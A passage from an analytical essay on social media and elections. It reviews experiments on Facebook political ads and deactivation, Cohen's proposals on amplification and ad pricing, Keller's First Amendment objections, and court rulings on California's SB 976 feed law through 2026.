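The 2020 project also tested political ads. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) replaced all political ads in the feeds of randomly chosen users with other ads for the last six weeks of the campaign. The study enrolled 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Meta paid for the research, according to the working-paper version.

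Removing the ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout, opinions of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate. For polarization and perceived legitimacy, the results rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations. This is less surprising given that most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, and that 46% of those that Facebook users saw asked for donations, while only 26% tried to persuade.

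The result for votes is less precise. Allcott and colleagues counted a vote for the candidate of the user's own party as plus one and a vote for the opponent as minus one. Seeing the ads raised this score by an estimated 2 votes per 100 people, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to just over 4. That range includes no effect, but also an effect large enough to matter in a close state if only one side advertised. Facebook ads are cheap, so the study could not rule out that they were worth the money to the campaigns.

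For a second group on Facebook, the researchers removed only the ads targeted with data the advertiser had supplied, such as lists of supporters or visitors to its website. These made up 62% of the political ads users normally saw. Removing them had no reliable effect either. Votes for Trump rose a little in this group, but the change was not significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested, and it did not appear when they removed all political ads.

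This result is evidence against the strongest fears about microtargeting, but the experiment only measured what happens when targeted ads are removed. It did not test whether a personalised message persuades the same people more than a general one. A campaign that uses its lists mainly to ask supporters for money has also hardly tried to exploit anyone's weaknesses. The result weakens Cohen's account less than it weakens accounts that rest on targeting alone, because she argued in 2022 that limits on targeting would miss much of the problem.

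Leaving the platform may have a larger effect than no longer seeing its ads. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote. Those who left Facebook may have become less likely to vote for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation removes access to friends, groups and news as well as the ranking, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of the platform's design.

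### Cohen's reply: a few successes are enough

Cohen anticipated this kind of evidence when she wrote in 2022 that the question is "not whether every attack works but whether some (enough)" can exploit the tools that platforms provide. A shop that buys ads cares about its average return, but a disinformation campaign can fail many times and still succeed if one story spreads to other platforms and then reaches television.

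She is right that average effects can hide rare ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false story leads one reader in 10,000 to threaten an election official. An experiment with 10,000 people in each group would produce, on average, one extra case, which no survey could distinguish from chance. Among ten million readers, there would be a thousand threats. None of these experiments was designed to detect an effect this rare, or could have detected it.

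But if ads change an election by moving large numbers of votes, the average voter's behaviour has to change too, so a precise average effect near zero is good evidence against mass persuasion for the people and weeks studied. Allcott and colleagues also found no significant effect on attitudes or votes among the users likely to see the most political ads. Cohen's reply is more convincing about violence, intimidation and the occasional story that gets out of control than about mass persuasion.

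The experiments also compare individuals who live in the same society. A person with a chronological feed still has friends on the ordinary one and hears from politicians and journalists who write with the algorithm in mind. The comparison cannot detect anything that affects both groups equally. Cohen's claim in 2023 was mostly about such effects. She compared platforms to human influence on the climate, which makes storms more extreme even though there have always been storms. This is a fair description of how platforms could matter without showing up in a trial, but climate scientists have long records from before and after the change, and the analogy does not provide any for platforms.

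Cohen's claim may be impossible to disprove. She did not say how many successes are "enough", and in 2022 she measured the success of an attack by how far it circulates. By that standard the evidence supports her, since ranking and resharing plainly affect what circulates. To find out whether the circulation also damages an election, researchers would need to follow particular disinformation campaigns through different ranking systems, or change the feeds of whole communities at once. They can't do much of either without the companies' data, and Bagchi and colleagues note that Facebook has not updated the dataset they used since 2022.

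## The rules Cohen proposes and their chances in court

Even if Cohen is right about the harm, a legislature still has to change a platform's design without unlawfully restricting speech. In 2020 Cohen offered preliminary thoughts on the kinds of legislation the platform frame might permit. In her 2022 and 2023 essays, she makes specific proposals and explains her doubts about limits on targeting, a popular idea.

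### Why limits on targeting fall short

The argument for such limits rests partly on an analogy with voting. Political scientists have found that single-party districts tend to entrench differences of opinion, and there is some evidence that ranked-choice voting makes politics more civil. Disinformation might also be less effective if campaigns had to address people of different politics together. In *A Systems Approach to Cheap Speech*, Cohen agrees with the election scholar Richard Hasen that targeting rules should supplement election law. But she expects them to do little against disinformation, because lawmakers would draft them from two bodies of law that both fail to address much of the problem.

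Election law mostly covers messages for or against a candidate. A legislature could extend it to ads about issues on the ballot, but many divisive messages are harder to classify, as Maryland found with the Russian ads about race and gun rights. Election law also exempts small sums from reporting, so it misses disinformation campaigns that spend little or buy no ads.

Privacy law usually treats privacy as control over personal data, so it permits targeting that people have agreed to. Political campaigns start with contact details that interested voters provide, and rely on those voters to spread the message. Privacy bills also tend to exempt contextual advertising, in which advertisers choose what content their ads appear beside rather than who sees them. Someone spreading a false story about vote counting could therefore buy ads next to conspiracy videos without using any personal data.

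The European Union has since adopted a targeting limit of this kind. Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025, permits the use of personal data to target online political ads only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It bans profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. Its definition of political advertising covers many issue ads, which addresses one of Cohen's criticisms. But the definition excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and the regulation still lets campaigns target supporters who consent.

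Google and Meta, the largest sellers of online ads, chose to leave the EU market for political ads. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024, and Meta followed in July 2025, extending its ban to ads on social issues. Both companies complained of legal uncertainty and of requirements that were hard to meet. Google had also withdrawn in response to Maryland's much narrower law. The EU withdrawals ended paid political microtargeting on these services more completely than the regulation required, but they also took a cheap way of reaching voters from honest candidates and did not change how the services rank unpaid posts. Dropping political ads, a small line of business, would not exempt a company from a rule that covered its whole ranking system.

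### What Cohen would change

Cohen's main complaint about targeting limits is that they ignore amplification. She made four proposals in 2022:

- Platforms could retrain their ranking systems to respond differently when an item spreads very fast.
- Facebook should end its XCheck exemptions for prominent accounts.
- Ad auctions should offer transparent, fair and equal prices.
- Companies should disclose how their ranking systems and auctions actually operate.

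She did not say how fast is too fast, or what a platform should do with an item that crosses the line.

In 2023, Cohen added detail to her proposals for advertising. She suggested that platforms hold ad prices steady for 30 or 60 minutes at a time, like the blocks of time that television stations sell. They could charge fixed rates for different types of advertiser, much as music licensing has one rate for large arenas and another for bars. Auditors would check that the platforms weren't counting bots as viewers. The aim is to stop advertisers from getting a lower price by writing ads that people rush to share.

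Equal pricing would remove only part of the advantage. In the earlier example, the county's registration notice had 1% engagement and the claim of vote rigging had 4%. If both advertisers pay a fixed $25 per 1,000 showings, the county gets 10 engagements at $2.50 each, and the other advertiser gets 40 at about 63 cents each. The platform would no longer give provocative ads a discount, but they would still get more engagement per dollar. Equal pricing would therefore work best alongside a change in how the platform ranks what people share.

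Cohen also wants to reduce data collection. Apps could receive location data from a platform but not send any back, and data about users' behaviour within an app would stay encrypted on their phones. She presents these rules mainly as consumer protection, because they would make it harder for swindlers and predatory lenders to find victims. The benefit to public debate would be a side effect. This emphasis may help in court, since a state could defend the rules without mentioning anyone's political opinions.

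The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closer to what Cohen has in mind than its companion, the Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections, but Cohen objected that it doesn't specify what reducing a risk requires. The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from combining data from one core service, such as a search engine, with data from another. Cohen called this kind of structural rule "an enormous step in the right direction", but warned that companies might get around it by building apps that send the same data to each service separately.

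### Keller's objection

Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar and former associate general counsel at Google, set out the main legal objection to regulating reach in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2021). She argues that although a platform may choose to host a post without recommending it, the government is not free to require that choice. Many reformers conclude that it could, because the speaker would still be free to speak. But the Supreme Court held in the *Playboy* case that content-based burdens on speech get the same scrutiny as content-based bans. A law that makes platforms demote false claims about an election is therefore no safer in court than one that makes them delete the claims.

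The two laws would also have similar side effects. A company that risks liability for promoting the wrong post will demote anything doubtful, including lawful posts. The Court worried about a similar effect in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it rejected a law that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. Demotion may be worse than deletion in one respect, because the public is less likely to notice it.

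Keller is more hopeful about content-neutral rules. One is a "circuit breaker", which would stop a platform from amplifying any item beyond a set number of views or rate of growth. It resembles Cohen's proposal to slow rapid spread, and Keller compares it to a limit on sound trucks that the Supreme Court upheld in 1949. But she points out that it would most affect breaking news, such as the video of George Floyd's death, and unknown speakers who suddenly find an audience. It would also slow both a false notice about a polling place and the county's correction.

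Keller thinks a law requiring a chronological feed would be harder to defend, because it would replace the platform's ranking with the state's and prevent the company from expressing even a simple message such as "I predict you'll like this". She prefers privacy and competition laws that give users more choice over what they see. Cohen doubts that more choice would help with communities that want disinformation, and Keller concedes that it would not cure echo chambers.

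Cohen answered Keller only briefly. In 2023 she wrote that she and other scholars had suggested that limits on platform design are "much likelier to survive" in court than rules about content. In a footnote, she credited Keller with taking such arguments seriously but described the objection as a fear of slippery slopes toward censorship, which is only part of it. Keller's main point is that switching from deletion to demotion gains nothing if the rule still depends on content. This point does not apply to a rule that ignores content. Keller also left advertisements out of her essay, so she did not consider Cohen's price rules.

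Cohen and Keller are therefore closer on the law than they seem, and disagree more about the cause of the problem. Keller suspects that critics overstate the role of advertising, because people forwarded dubious political emails in the 1990s and later spread election falsehoods on WhatsApp, which had neither ads nor ranking when she wrote. If Keller is right, Cohen's rules would achieve less than Cohen hopes, and a state would find it harder to justify their burden on speech.

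Keller has remained sceptical of direct regulation, saying in *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech* (April 2025) that courts had rightly rejected laws that let the government set new rules for online speech.

### What *Moody* decided and left open

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform that compiles a feed according to its own content standards is making expressive choices, as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

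This makes part of Cohen's argument risky to use. If a state defends a ranking law as a cure for factionalism, it is arguing that people see the wrong mix of opinions, and Texas lost with that argument. The state would have a better chance if it defended the law as protection against the misuse of personal data. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but used only intermediate scrutiny, because the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from a foreign adversary was unrelated to what people said on TikTok. However, few platform laws will have as strong a national security justification.

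The majority in *Moody* also said in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online". This gap matters for Cohen's proposals because the system she describes, which promotes whatever gets engagement, is close to that kind of feed. Real feeds usually combine responses to user behaviour with something that looks more like editing. Facebook predicts engagement but, as Keller noted, also demotes posts that come close to breaking its rules. A careful legislature might therefore restrict only the use of behavioural data in ranking and let companies apply any content standards they liked.

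### California's feed law

California had already passed a similar law, though only for children. SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers any feed that selects or ranks users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Minors can still search for posts and follow the accounts they choose. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued to block this rule and several others. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the Ninth Circuit's decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025).

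| Provision of SB 976 | Result by September 2025 | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No personalized feeds without consent | Not blocked | NetChoice could not sue for its members on this point and had too little evidence about other sites |
| No counts of likes or shares | Blocked | Content-based, and failed strict scrutiny |
| Minors' posts visible only to connected users | Not blocked | Content-neutral, and passed intermediate scrutiny |
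| Limits on notifications | Blocked by the trial court | California did not appeal |
| Yearly reports on the number of minors | Blocked by the trial court | California did not appeal |
| Age checks from 2027 | Not blocked | Too early to judge, since the state had not written the rules |

The ruling on feeds did not establish that the limits are constitutional. Nelson reasoned that the more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive. A court would therefore need evidence about each company's system, and NetChoice had described only a few. To have the rule struck down for everyone, NetChoice would also have had to show how the rule applied to thousands of other sites. Nelson admitted that this may be unrealistic.

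Some of his reasoning helps Cohen. He held that the law as a whole was content-neutral, though he called this a close question because the law exempts sites that users visit only to trade or write reviews. He also upheld the privacy default even though it was "not perfectly tailored", citing *Williams-Yulee*, the case about the Florida judicial candidate.

However, a rule that seems to change only a platform's design is not necessarily content-neutral, as the rule on like counts shows. The number of likes under a post is information, and California had forbidden platforms to communicate it. Nelson thought the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead.

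Cohen's disclosure proposals raise a First Amendment problem because they would compel companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Requiring platforms to publish ad prices looks safer, since prices are ordinary commercial facts, but requiring them to explain how they rank political posts would be closer to what the court blocked.

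### The 2026 rulings

NetChoice argued in its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) that the panel had read *Moody* too narrowly and had given courts no workable test for deciding when a feed is expressive. Meta, TikTok and Google also sued separately, which let them present evidence about their own feeds. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila, who had heard the original case, again refused to block the feed limits in an *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. He held that the ranking systems carry no expressive message of their own and so fall outside the First Amendment, according to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* (2026). MLex, a legal news service, quotes him comparing the algorithms to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

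Cohen set aside this question of coverage in 2020 because the Supreme Court seemed likely to decide it the other way. If Davila's view prevails, a state could regulate this kind of ranking without justifying the effect on the platform's speech. But the mirror metaphor fits awkwardly with Cohen's view that the feed also serves the platform's need for engagement. The more a state stresses that a company engineered its feed, the more easily the company can reply that engineering involves editorial choices. The state's best answer is probably that trying to keep people on an app is a commercial aim, not a message to them.

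Users also have rights, which critics of the decision emphasize. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, objects that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful material they enjoy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar argument in the companies' case in September (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*). By then, Davila had also refused to suspend the feed limits while the companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit (MLex, 2026, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*).

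In June 2026 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled for Ohio on a law restricting minors' use of social media. In *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling*, a post on the blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) blames the ruling on a "moral panic" about children.

### From children to voters

The California and Ohio laws both concern children, not elections. Courts accept that states have a special interest in protecting minors, and parents in California can lift the restrictions. An election law would apply to adults reading about politics, and nobody could consent on their behalf. Davila's view that ranking is not expression could also apply to adults because it doesn't depend on the user's age, but the states' arguments about addiction and mental health would not carry over.

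After these rulings, the safest design law would probably not mention elections. It would cover all ranked posts or all ads throughout the year, and the state would defend it as a matter of privacy or fair dealing. A court would then likely apply intermediate scrutiny. The drawback is that a law meant to slow election lies would also slow unrelated posts, such as recipes and football highlights, and the state would have to show that the law did not burden much more speech than necessary.

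A legislature could instead limit the law to political posts in the weeks before a vote. That would fit the harm better, but it would make the law content-based and bring back strict scrutiny. The state would then need strong evidence that ranking damages elections, and the experiments on feeds and ads offer little evidence about votes. Cohen argued in 2020 that a well-framed election law could survive even strict scrutiny. The California rulings have not tested that claim. The Ninth Circuit applied only intermediate scrutiny to the design rule it upheld on its merits, and the rule it reviewed under strict scrutiny failed.
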